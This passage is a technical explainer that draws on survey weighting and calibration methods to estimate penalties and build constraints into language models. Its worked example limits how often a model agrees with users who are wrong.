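Even the best method removed only about 30% of the error. Adding the political variables to raking reduced the error by 1.4 points, and replacing raking with the best alternative reduced it by at most another 0.3. With raking, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews reduced the margin of error from ±1.8 to ±0.5 points, but the average bias stayed at 6.3.

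The gains were largest for questions closely related to a weighting variable. On political engagement, weighting on the full set of variables cut the average error from 22.3 points to 10.6, probably because registered voters were heavily over-represented and the weights corrected this. The samples still overstated turnout in the 2014 election by 17 points, although some respondents may have falsely said they voted.

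Weighting made the answers on personal finance worse. The samples contained too many people with low incomes but also too many with postgraduate degrees. Correcting for education gave less weight to highly educated respondents, who tend to be better off, so the weighted samples became even poorer. Constraining a policy could have a similar effect. Suppose training made a model curt in general, but its agreeing responses are still warmer than its corrections. A limit on agreement would then make the average response colder.

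These results are not unusual. Mercer (2017) reports a comparison in which weighting increased the error in 12 of 17 online samples. The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt In Samples* (2023) found that the firm's online panel still differed from a Pew reference survey on volunteering and party affiliation after demographic weighting.

We can't predict from the survey results how much a given repair will restore, because a trained policy and an opt-in panel go wrong for different reasons. But the results suggest that developers should put more effort into choosing features than into choosing a divergence. Developers should also directly measure the qualities they care about, because an agreement rate of exactly 30% is not evidence about any of those qualities.

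### Other distances and their weights

Deville and Särndal put raking in a larger family of methods called *calibration*. Each method finds the weights $w_k$ that match the known totals while staying as close as possible to the initial weights $d_k$, and the methods differ only in how they measure closeness. With equal importance for every respondent, the solution is

$$w_k = d_k\,F(x_k^\top \lambda),$$

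where $x_k$ lists the respondent's values on the weighting variables, $\lambda$ contains one multiplier per total, and the distance determines the function $F$.

| Method | $F(u)$ | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (chi-squared) | $1 + u$ | Some weights may be negative |
| Multiplicative (KL, raking) | $e^u$ | Some weights may be very large |
| Swapped KL | $1/(1-u)$ | There may be no solution |
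| Bounded | Stays between chosen limits $L$ and $U$ | There may be no solution |

Negative weights are awkward in a survey, but a policy cannot have them at all because a response cannot have a negative probability. The chi-squared projection of a policy therefore needs an extra condition that keeps every probability at or above zero. Under a strict limit, this condition causes the projection to set the probability of some responses to exactly zero.

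Deville and Särndal prove that in large samples all these methods give nearly the same estimates, with the same variance to a first approximation. This is because a random sample misses the population totals only by chance. As the sample grows, the gap shrinks and so do the multipliers, and every $F(u)$ is approximately $1 + u$ when $u$ is close to zero. Deville and Särndal conclude that statisticians may choose a method for its convenience. Raking's cycle typically takes 15 to 20 iterations, while Newton's method, which adjusts all the multipliers together, takes three to five.

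The equivalence doesn't hold for policies. The gap between 60% and 30% agreement is a real difference between the trained policy and the target, so drawing more responses doesn't shrink it. The multipliers stay large, so different divergences can give clearly different policies, as they did in the earlier comparison with graded scores.

### Trimming large weights

Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few heavily weighted people can dominate the result. A common summary is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted interviews that would give the same precision:

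$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

Giving 600 people a weight of 0.5 and 400 a weight of 1.75 reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 727. The reduction is much greater if 99% of the sample are graduates and the population share is still 30%. The ten non-graduates then each need a weight of 70, and the effective sample size falls to about 20.

Pollsters often *trim* such weights, accepting some bias in return for less variance. If the firm cuts the weight of 70 to 10, the effective sample size rises to 147, but non-graduates then make up 25% of the weighted sample instead of 70%. Bounded calibration keeps the weights within limits and still matches every total, provided such weights exist. With an upper limit of 10, none exist here, because the ten non-graduates could represent at most 100 of the 1,000 rather than the 700 required.

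For a policy, trimming corresponds to a cap on the tilt strength. If the trained policy agrees 99% of the time, a 30% limit requires a tilt strength of 5.44. The trimmed weights correspond to a strength of 3.50, which leaves the agreement rate at 75%. Developers might accept this on a few extreme prompts if they don't trust the rare responses that the full tilt would magnify, but they should report the resulting rate, not the intended limit.

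### Entropy balancing

Researchers use the same projection, called entropy balancing, to estimate causal effects. Suppose they want to know whether a training programme raised its participants' earnings, and participants differ from non-participants in age and education. Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, reweights the non-participants so that their average age and education equal the participants', while keeping the weights as close as possible in KL divergence to their starting values. The weighted average of the non-participants' earnings then estimates what participants would have earned on average without the programme.

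The weights are again an exponential tilt, and the method finds them by minimising a convex function with one variable per constraint. Researchers can constrain variances and interactions as well as averages because they have the participants' full data, whereas a pollster often has only a few published totals. Like the researchers, developers can use many constraints, since they can sample from the base policy and compare it with the trained policy on any feature they can score.

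Matching these averages is not enough for a valid causal estimate. Hainmueller also assumes that people with the same measured characteristics would have had the same average earnings without the programme, whether or not they took part. He also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of participant has a counterpart among the non-participants. If overlap is poor, there may be no solution, or a few people may get very large weights.

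Zhao and Percival (2017), in *Entropy Balancing is Doubly Robust*, show that entropy balancing gives a consistent estimate if either the outcome without treatment or the log-odds of treatment is a linear function of the balanced characteristics. For a policy, the first condition would be that a quality such as accuracy depends on the constrained features in the same linear way before and after training. The second would be that training changed the base policy only by tilting those features. If either condition held, and the constraints returned every feature's average to its base level on each prompt, the projection would restore the quality to its base level. If constraining agreement alone does not restore accuracy, developers can look for another feature that accounts for the change and constrain that too.

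### Where the comparison breaks down

A survey weight changes how much a person's answers count, but not the answers themselves. If a polling firm halves every graduate's weight, the share of graduates who voted stays the same. Similarly, selecting among responses that the trained policy has already written can change how common each group of responses is without changing the mix within each group.

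Retraining is different because the model writes new responses. It might meet the limit by evading questions it used to answer with agreement. In the accuracy example, the exact projection raises accurate corrections from 20% of responses to 35%. A retrained model that turned half of its agreement into evasion would also meet the limit, but its accurate corrections would stay at 20%. Its policy would be 0.250 nats from the trained policy, compared with 0.184 for the projection, so even a fairly small departure from the optimum could remove the whole gain in accuracy. The new model could also produce kinds of evasion that were too rare to appear in the samples on which developers checked the matching condition, so they need to check both groups again using the new model's responses.

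Changing the model can also change the prompts, because a user's next message depends on the model's last answer. In a survey, the population totals stay the same however the pollster weights the sample. A model that corrects users more often will probably face more objections such as "Are you sure?". If it agrees with users more often after an objection than on a first question, its overall agreement rate could exceed a limit on the average that it met on the old mix of prompts.

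## Estimating the penalty from samples

In the running example, the tilt strength is 1.25 because the trained policy agrees exactly 60% of the time and the limit is 30%. In practice, developers can only estimate such rates from samples. They can use the same samples to estimate the tilt strength, and therefore the penalty $\lambda = \beta\eta$, before they train anything.

### The sampled dual function

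The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect $N$ prompts to which the constraint applies, such as prompts where the user is wrong.
2. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt from the trained policy.
3. Score every response for agreement, writing $A_{ik}$ for the score of response $k$ to prompt $i$.
4. Form the *sampled dual function*, in which $c$ is the limit:

$$\hat D(\eta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\eta A_{ik}}\Big) + \eta c.$$

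5. Find the $\eta \ge 0$ at which this function is smallest.

The function comes from the Lagrangian in the derivation of the tilt. For a given $\eta$, the Lagrangian's minimum over all policies is $-\log Z_\eta - \eta c$. This is a lower bound on the divergence of any permitted policy, and the right $\eta$ maximises it. Flipping the sign gives a function to minimise, $\log Z_\eta + \eta c$, and the average of $e^{-\eta A}$ over the sampled responses estimates $Z_\eta$.

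With exact rates, the dual function of the running example is $\log(0.4 + 0.6e^{-\eta}) + 0.3\eta$. It equals 0 at $\eta = 0$ and reaches its minimum of $-0.184$ at $\eta = 1.25$. The minimum is always minus the divergence of the projected policy from the original policy, so the same calculation estimates how much the repair will change the model.

The slope of the dual function is the limit minus the tilted policy's agreement rate. The derivative of this slope with respect to $\eta$ is the variance of the feature under the tilted policy, averaged over prompts. A variance can't be negative, so the slope never decreases, and the agreement rate falls steadily as $\eta$ grows and the tilt gets stronger. Near 30% agreement the variance is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, so raising $\eta$ by 0.1 lowers the rate by about 2 points.

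A single constraint needs only a binary search. Developers first check the rate at $\eta = 0$. If it is already within the limit, the penalty is zero. Otherwise they pick an interval, say 0 to 10, and try the midpoint. In the running example, $\eta = 5$ gives 1.0% agreement, which is too low, so the right penalty lies in the lower half. The next midpoint, 2.5, gives 11%, and the one after that, 1.25, gives 30.06%. Twenty halvings locate the penalty to within 0.00001. The search takes almost no time because it reuses the same scores at every step.

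Khalifa and colleagues fitted their tilts in a similar way, using only the features and samples from GPT-2. They minimised the squared gap between the target average and the weighted average of the samples, and stopped once it fell below 0.01. For a single agreement rate, that tolerance would allow an error of up to 10 percentage points, so a repair like this one needs a stricter stopping rule.

### Starting from the trained policy or the base policy

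Huang and colleagues introduced the two-stage recipe of first finding the penalty from samples and then training the model once. In the main version of their method, the samples come from the base policy, and a reward model scores them too. The dual function is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{(r_{ik} - \lambda A_{ik})/\beta}\Big) + \lambda c,$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the reward. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ converts base-policy samples into estimates for the policy that training would produce. Developers can use this version before preference training has happened, and can reuse the same scores to try other limits or other values of $\beta$. But it relies on the idealised formula for the trained policy, and the weights can be very uneven.

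In the Great Wall example, reweighting samples from the base policy to match the projected policy gives an effective sample size of 53%. Reweighting samples from the trained policy gives 73%, because that policy is closer to the projected policy.

The rare, eloquent agreeing response from the section on diagnosis causes a much bigger problem. It makes up 0.3% of the base policy's responses, but with $\beta = 0.25$ it dominates after training and agreement reaches 93%. If developers draw 128 responses to each prompt from the base policy, 68% of the prompts will have no example of this response. The estimate of the trained policy's agreement rate from the weighted samples is then about 32%, and the search returns a tilt strength of about 1.0 instead of 3.4. A tilt strength of 1.0 would leave agreement above 80%.

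Samples from the trained policy contain plenty of these responses, because training has already made them common. The samples also need no reward scores. Huang and colleagues also derive a version for developers who have preference data but no reward model. This approach is usually the better starting point for a model that already exists, but developers still need samples from the base policy if that policy's rate sets the limit.

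### Too few responses per prompt

The sampled dual function has a bias that more prompts can't remove. Suppose developers sample four responses to each prompt, and the trained policy agrees with the user 60% of the time on every prompt. On 13% of the prompts, all four responses agree with the user, so reweighting them can't lower the rate of agreement there. The search compensates by tilting the policy too far on the other prompts. The table shows the result for an unlimited number of prompts.

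| Responses per prompt | Estimated tilt strength | Agreement rate it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.81 | 19.7% |
| 20 | 1.32 | 28.6% |
| 128 | 1.26 | 29.8% |
| No sampling error | 1.25 | 30% |

Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data. Their estimated penalty stabilised with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially under strict limits. They advise developers to focus more on the number of responses per prompt than on the number of prompts.

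Pooling the responses to all prompts would avoid the bias if every prompt had the same agreement rate. When rates differ, pooling changes the mix of prompts, as in the survey comparison, and makes the tilt too weak.

### How precise the estimate is

Suppose the base policy sets the limit, and developers score 1,000 independent responses from each policy. The estimated tilt strength is the difference between two log-odds. A log-odds estimated from $n$ responses at rate $p$ has a variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$, so the standard error is

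$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1000 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} + \frac{1}{1000 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}} = 0.094.$$

The 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 1.44. Tilts at the two ends would give agreement rates of 34% and 26%.

Developers can also use the same samples to predict other qualities of the projected policy. They weight each agreeing response from the trained policy by 0.5 and each other response by 1.75, then average the quality they want to predict. In the earlier accuracy example, they would learn before any training that only 35% of the projected policy's answers are accurate corrections. Because the effective sample size is 73% of the actual number, 1,000 responses give a margin of error of about ±3.5 points on that figure, instead of ±3.0.

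These figures assume independent responses, but repeated responses to one prompt add little evidence about other prompts. Suppose differences between prompts account for half of the variance in agreement. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts then provide about as much information as 180 independent ones, and the standard error of the difference in log-odds rises from 0.09 to about 0.22. Using the same prompts for both policies reduces this error somewhat, since prompts that elicit agreement from one policy tend to elicit it from the other.

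The bootstrap described earlier accounts for this if developers resample each prompt together with both policies' responses to it, and repeat the search on each resample. Chittepu and colleagues do this for Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which estimates a penalty and applies it without retraining the model. Their 10,000 repetitions took about two minutes. They then use the 97.5th percentile of the estimates as the penalty, to allow for differences between the test prompts and real ones. Resampling can't measure such differences, so the choice of percentile is a rule of thumb, as they acknowledge.

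### Rare behaviours

Suppose training raised the rate of a dangerous behaviour from one response in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The tilt strength needed to undo this is 2.3. A sample of 1,000 responses from the trained policy contains one case on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of the same size from the base policy probably contains none, in which case the estimated limit would be zero and the estimated tilt strength infinite.

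For a rare behaviour, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of cases of it in the sample. Matching the precision of the running example would take about 224 cases from each policy, which means sampling about 224,000 responses from the trained policy and 2.2 million from the base policy.

Developers need fewer responses if they sample mainly from the prompts that cause the behaviour. If every case comes from 1% of prompts, the trained policy's rate on those prompts is 10%, and 1,000 responses to them would contain about 100 cases. This works only if developers can identify the prompts and know how common they are.

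Another option is to sample from a modified model that shows the behaviour more often, perhaps because its instructions ask for it. Each response is then weighted by its probability under the original policy divided by its probability under the modified one. Both probabilities are easy to compute, but the ratios vary widely for long responses. If the modified model produces 500 cases and the logarithms of their weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the effective sample size is only about 9. Some forms of the behaviour that occur in normal use may also be rare in the modified model's responses.

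### Predictions tested on fine-tuned models

Huang and colleagues tested whether a penalty estimated from samples has the predicted effect after training. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7B, an openly available fine-tuned model, and scored them for helpfulness and safety with existing reward models. They then trained eight versions of the model with $\beta = 0.1$ and different penalties, and measured how much safer each was than the original on new prompts.

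| Penalty | Predicted safety gain | 95% interval after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the interval, and in the other two cases the trained model was safer than predicted. With the weakest penalty, training for helpfulness made the model less safe, as predicted from the samples. At the three strongest penalties, the predictions lie in the upper part of the interval, so the trained models may have fallen slightly short of them.

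This is good evidence that the calculation carries over to a real network, at least for one 7-billion-parameter model and one constraint. But the same safety model set the penalty and measured the result, so the experiment doesn't test whether the safety model's scores were right. Huang and colleagues bound the effect of errors in those scores in a separate theorem.

### A guarantee for finite samples

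Chittepu and colleagues prove how close the estimated penalty comes to the true one. Let $R$ and $C$ be the largest absolute values of the reward and of the harm score, $\Lambda$ the largest penalty in the search, and $\mu$ the smallest second derivative of the dual function over that range. If the true penalty is not too near either end of the range, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most $\varepsilon/\mu$, where

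$$\varepsilon = \underbrace{C\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{N}\log\tfrac{2N+2}{\delta}}}_{\text{prompts}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\Lambda C^2}{N\beta}}_{\text{grid}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{C\rho\,(2+\rho)}{2\sqrt K}}_{\text{responses}}, \qquad \rho = e^{2(R+\Lambda C)/\beta}.$$

The first term accounts for the limited number of prompts. The second comes from the proof, which uses the slope on a grid of penalties, and accounts for the gaps between grid points. The third accounts for the limited number of responses per prompt, and adding prompts does not reduce it. Dividing by $\mu$ means the estimate is less reliable where the dual function is nearly flat, which happens when the tilted policy's harm scores hardly vary.

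The third term is too large for the theorem to be useful in choosing a sample size. With $R = C = \Lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, bringing the term below 0.1 would require about 240 million responses per prompt. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the factor in front of $1/\sqrt K$ to about $3 \times 10^{34}$. Halving $\beta$ squares $\rho$, so the guarantee weakens very quickly as the KL penalty on training decreases.

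The bound covers the worst case, and the bias in the running example was far smaller. But the eloquent response shows that the bias can still be large when $\beta$ is small. This is another reason to sample from the trained policy, since the weights then don't depend on the reward.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They estimated the penalty from 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, then used best-of-20 selection with the corrected reward. In both models, the estimated penalty was close to the smallest one that met the limit, and larger penalties made the responses less helpful. They found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also varied the limit for the smaller Llama model.

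| Limit on average harm score | Estimated penalty | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The first limit was already satisfied, so the penalty was zero. Most of the others were met with about 0.13 to spare, probably because the researchers chose the upper end of the estimated range. The penalty rose sharply as the limit approached the lowest average harm score that the model's own responses could reach. A developer who sees this should relax the limit or retrain the model on better responses, because a very large penalty selects almost entirely for low harm scores.

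The match between theory and measurement is partly empirical, because best-of-20 depends only on how the corrected reward ranks the responses and so isn't exactly an exponential tilt. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the penalty would be unsuitable for selecting from fewer candidates than the number of responses per prompt used to estimate it.

### Updating the penalty during training

The older approach is to adjust the penalty while the model trains. Such *primal–dual* methods alternate between improving the policy under the current penalty and changing the penalty according to the measured rate:

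$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{measured rate} - c)\},$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Safe RLHF works this way. The update follows the slope of the dual function, but measures it on a model in training instead of calculating it from stored samples.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) proposes training the model afresh for each new penalty. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a reinforcement-learning loop. With a limit of zero on the average harm score, a penalty of 0.4 gave a score of −0.58 and an average reward of 4.26. A penalty of 1 reduced the harm score to −9.47, much further than necessary, and the reward to 2.90. Each adjustment to the penalty requires another training run, whereas the sampled dual function can be used to find the penalty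 before the first run.

Training only briefly between adjustments takes less compute, but can make the penalty oscillate. While the rate is above the limit, the penalty keeps rising, even if it is already high enough and the model only needs more training. The rate then drops too far, the penalty falls, and the cycle repeats. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a simple problem in which one player raises the product $xy$ by changing $x$ and the other lowers it by changing $y$. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step, or about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. A KL penalty damps this spiral, but the objective is still linear in $\lambda$, so the usual convergence guarantees don't apply.

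Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, prove a guarantee for a method that retrains the model in each of $T$ rounds. The loss in the training objective and the violation of the limit are each bounded by a term proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, plus errors from estimating the harm score and from gaps in the preference data. The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all the rounds, while developers normally deploy the last one. The experiments simplified the method. Some runs kept the penalty fixed, and others started from a model trained with a fixed penalty and updated it using an existing harm model.

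Li and colleagues address the last-model problem with *optimistic* updates, which predict the next step for both the policy and the penalty, then correct it. They prove that the final policy converges to the solution if training can reach any distribution, and gets close to it if a neural network has to approximate the distribution.

Primal–dual methods have one advantage over a penalty fixed in advance: they respond to what the network learned. The sampled dual function gives the right penalty for an ideal policy, which a real model may not match. Developers can get most of this advantage with a single correction. If the repaired model agrees 34% of the time on fresh prompts instead of the target 30%, its log-odds are 0.18 too high. They can add 0.18 to the tilt strength, multiply the sum by $\beta$ to get the new penalty, and continue training.

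## Building the correction into the model

The tilt formula gives the projected policy's probability for every response, but developers still need a model that generates responses with those probabilities. They can leave the trained model unchanged and correct its output each time it answers, or train it further until its own output follows the formula.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest correction needs no training. On each prompt where the user is wrong, the system draws a response from the trained model, and a judge checks whether the response agrees with the user. The system returns every response that doesn't agree. It returns an agreeing response with probability $e^{-1.25}$, or 28.6%, and otherwise discards it and draws another.

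Of all drafts, 40% pass because they don't agree with the user, and another 0.6 × 28.6% = 17.1% agree but still pass. So 57.1% of drafts pass, and 17.1/57.1 = 30% of the answers users see agree with them. The method reproduces the whole projected policy, including the mix of responses within each group. The chance that a draft is the response $y$ and passes is $\tau(y)\,e^{-\eta A(y)}$. Dividing this by the overall pass rate, $Z_\eta$, gives the tilt formula. The system redraws for the same prompt, so the mix of prompts doesn't change.

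Rejection sampling takes 1/0.571 = 1.75 drafts per answer on average. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of drafts grows with the largest ratio between a response's new probability and its old one. Here that ratio is 1.75, because the repair multiplies the probability of every non-agreeing response by 1.75. If each prompt has its own 30% limit, the average rises to 7 drafts where the trained policy agrees 90% of the time and to 70 where it agrees 99% of the time. A shared tilt strength of 1.25 never needs more than 3.5 drafts on average, but it does little to reduce agreement on such prompts.

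Developers can cap the number of drafts with a small loss of accuracy. The agreement rate is 35.5% if the system returns the third draft whatever it contains, and 31.0% with a cap of five drafts.

Another fallback is to decline to answer. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) use this fallback to limit factual errors in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*. They accept only responses whose factuality score passes a threshold, and they add an abstention, with a small fixed weight, to the model's possible responses. If the abstention had a weight of 1% and the system accepted only non-agreeing responses, it would abstain 2.5% of the time on prompts where 40% of the model's responses don't agree, and 91% of the time on prompts where only 0.1% don't. The system would therefore abstain most often on prompts where the model rarely produces an acceptable response.

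The main drawback of rejection sampling is that the judge has to score every draft in deployment. The gate also has to run on each live prompt to decide whether the user is wrong. Users can't read an answer while the model is writing it, because the judge needs the complete text. Anyone who obtains the model's weights also has the uncorrected model.

### Correcting one token at a time

A system can avoid discarding whole drafts by adjusting the probability of each token before the model writes it. The exact adjustment follows from the tilt formula. Let $s$ be the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and let $q(s)$ be the probability that the response will end in agreement if the trained policy finishes it. The expected tilt of the finished response is then

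$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[e^{-\eta A} \mid s\big] = 1 - (1 - e^{-\eta})\,q(s).$$

Under the projected policy, the total probability of all responses that begin with $s$ is their total probability under the trained policy times $V(s)/Z_\eta$. The same holds for responses that begin with $s$ followed by a token $a$. Dividing the second total by the first gives the probability of the next token:

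$$\pi_\eta(a \mid s) = \tau(a \mid s)\,\frac{V(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

When we multiply these corrections along a response, each $V$ cancels except the first and the last, which leaves $e^{-\eta A}/Z_\eta$.

As an example, suppose that the trained policy has three ways to open its answer, each a single token.

| Opening | Trained policy | Chance of ending in agreement | Correction | Projected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
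| "Yes" | 40% | 100% | 0.5 | 20% |
| "Good question" | 40% | 50% | 1.125 | 45% |
| "No" | 20% | 0% | 1.75 | 35% |

The correction makes "Good question" slightly more common, because responses that start this way agree less often than average. At later tokens, the correction lowers the chance of agreement after this opening from 50% to 22%. The overall rate of agreement is 20% + 0.45 × 22% ≈ 30%.

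Nobody knows $q(s)$, but developers can estimate it. They have the trained model finish many responses, label every partial version of each response with the verdict on the finished one, and fit a classifier to the labels. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a related approach that trains a reward model to predict the final score from any point in a response. For a binary feature, $q(s)$ doesn't depend on the tilt strength, so one classifier works for any limit.

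A common shortcut distorts the result even if the classifier is perfect. Einbinder and colleagues describe several decoding methods that multiply each token's probability by the exponential of its estimated chance of a good outcome. In the notation used here, the factor is $e^{-\eta q}$, whereas the exact correction averages $e^{-\eta A}$ over the possible endings. The two match if a single token determines whether the response will agree. But if the outcome becomes clear over many tokens, the shortcut gives an agreement rate of about 31% in the running example. On prompts where the trained policy agrees 90% of the time, the tilt strength that should reduce the rate to 30% reduces it only to about 54%.

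*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem in training. If each token's target is computed from expected rewards, the product of these targets is generally not the right target for the whole response. The product is right if the targets are computed from *soft values*, which correspond to the logarithm of $V(s)$.

Errors in the classifier cause a second distortion, which can grow with the length of the response. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate it with a model that writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a target policy that never uses *c*. The exact correction chooses *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the estimate of $V$ is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*. The sampler then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time, a bias that is hard to notice at any single step. But the total variation distance from the target, which can be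 at most 1, is 0.19 for strings of 100 letters and 0.55 for strings of 1,000. The sampler still never writes *c*, so checking the constraint would not reveal the error. Similarly, a classifier that slightly underestimates the chance of agreement after polite phrases would make a model more polite throughout its answers.

Recent decoding methods deal with such errors in several ways. VGB, an algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues, lets the sampler backtrack. At each step it either adds a token or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the model and the estimated values. If it runs long enough and the scores of finished responses are right, those responses follow the target distribution even when the estimates for unfinished ones are wrong. In tests on bracket sequences and Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution better than simpler samplers, though backtracking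 takes additional steps. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that errors don't build up if the estimates are consistent with one another, meaning they are together the exact values for some other tilt.

With the token threshold of Einbinder and colleagues, described earlier, an error in the estimated chance matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. With a tilt, errors of up to 0.1 can shift a next-token distribution by as much as 6 percentage points at a tilt strength of 1.25. The threshold suits outright bans, but it can't produce a 30% agreement rate. A finished agreeing response has no chance of being a non-agreeing one, so with exact estimates any positive threshold removes agreement completely.

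The problem also affects *masked diffusion models*, which fill in the blanks of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) proves that sampling exactly under a format constraint in each round can still bias the finished text, because the model revises its predictions between rounds. The paper corrects the bias with *sequential Monte Carlo*, which develops several drafts in parallel and repeatedly copies some and drops others according to their weights.

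For a repair as mild as the one in the running example, next-token correction saves little computation, because rejection sampling needs only 1.75 drafts on average. It is more useful when acceptable responses are rare or when users need to see the text as the model writes it. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the largest probability ratio for a whole response can reach $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens, even if no single token's ratio exceeds 2.

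### Training with a penalty

To avoid running a judge in deployment, developers can train the correction into the network. If they still have the original reward model, they can repeat preference training with the corrected reward $r - \lambda A$ derived earlier.

Training on the corrected reward produces the projected policy only if it reaches the optimum of reward minus weighted KL. Without the KL term, the best policy for any prompt would always give the response with the highest corrected reward. Except in exact ties, it would agree either always or never, depending on the penalty, so no penalty would produce a rate of 30%. The KL term also preserves the mix of responses within each group.

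If the model was trained without a KL penalty, developers should train it towards its own tilted version, as described earlier, with $-\lambda A$ as the only reward. Only the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ affects the optimum, so a penalty of 0.125 with a KL weight of 0.1 gives the same optimum as a penalty of 1.25 with a weight of 1.

The earlier identity for preference training also shows the effect of stopping this training early. The objective falls short of its maximum by $\beta$ times the current policy's divergence from the projected policy. This gap is $0.192\beta$ when training starts, but only $0.023\beta$ for a policy that agrees 40% of the time with the right mix within each group. Training can therefore achieve 88% of the possible gain while the agreement rate is still 10 points above the limit. At 97% of the gain, the rate is still 35%. Developers need to track the agreement rate itself,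 because a flattened training curve is not enough evidence that the repair is complete.

Zhang proposes fitting the optimum by regression instead. In the running example, the probability of each agreeing response should change by a factor of 0.5 and that of every other response by a factor of 1.75, so the target logarithms of the ratio of new to old probability are −0.69 and 0.56. Developers can sample responses from the trained model once, have the judge score them, and train the network to match these targets by least squares.

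If the agreement rate differs between prompts, the targets differ too. With a shared tilt strength, however, the log-ratio plus $\eta A$ must be the same for every response to a given prompt, so developers can instead train the network to minimise the variance of this sum within each prompt. This requires at least two responses per prompt. Developers who have estimated the penalty from samples already have suitable data.

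If the network can represent the projected policy, the regression and the penalised objective have the same solution. Otherwise their solutions can differ, because the penalised objective weights errors by the new policy's probabilities and the regression by the old policy's. Zhang designed the method for training agents on data from older copies of a model, so using it to remove a behaviour would be a new application.

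Penalised training works less well on rare behaviours, which it seldom samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* shows this with a small model that completes the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the total probability of offensive completions can be calculated exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress. When a second model learned to find low-reward completions for the first to train on, the probability continued to fall, and the average reward was almost the same. Sampling from both models takes roughly twice as much computation per training step. The additional loss also changes what training optimises, so the result is no longer exactly the projection.

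### Matching the target distribution

Developers can also use rejection sampling to produce training data, then fine-tune the trained model to imitate the responses that pass the filter. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the model learns the projected policy, and developers no longer need the judge.

In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues introduced a form of *distributional policy gradient* that extends this idea to targets far from the original model. The algorithm has four steps.

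1. Draw responses from a sampling model, which at first is the original model.
2. Weight each response by its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the sampling model. The target probability needs to be known only up to a constant factor.
3. Adjust the network to make each response more likely, in proportion to its weight.
4. Estimate whether the network is now closer to the target than the sampling model is. If so, use the network as the new sampling model, and repeat.

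In the running example, the first round would give agreeing responses a weight of 0.286 and all others a weight of 1. The fourth step matters more when acceptable responses are rare, because most samples from the original model then have almost no weight.

The algorithm and penalised training both minimise a KL divergence between two policies, but they put the policies in opposite order. A network that can't match the target exactly may therefore end up with a different policy under each method.

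Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, and the target was 50%. Training raised the share to about 36%, roughly three quarters of the required change in log-odds. This was an early demonstration that a language model can learn a distributional constraint, but it also showed that the trained network can fall well short of the target. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since the model was small and later methods have done better.

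*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) closed most of a similar gap by applying rejection sampling to the trained network. Standard rejection sampling needs an upper bound on the ratio between the target's probabilities and the network's. A penalty applied to the original model provides one automatically, but a retrained network usually doesn't. Eikema and colleagues therefore choose a cap and treat any larger ratio as equal to the cap. A higher cap brings the accepted samples closer to the target but causes more rejections.

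A harder version of the task also required every biography to be about a scientist. The trained network wrote about women 27.3% of the time. When the sampler accepted one draft in ten, the share rose to 44.8%, and at one in a thousand it reached 49.5%.

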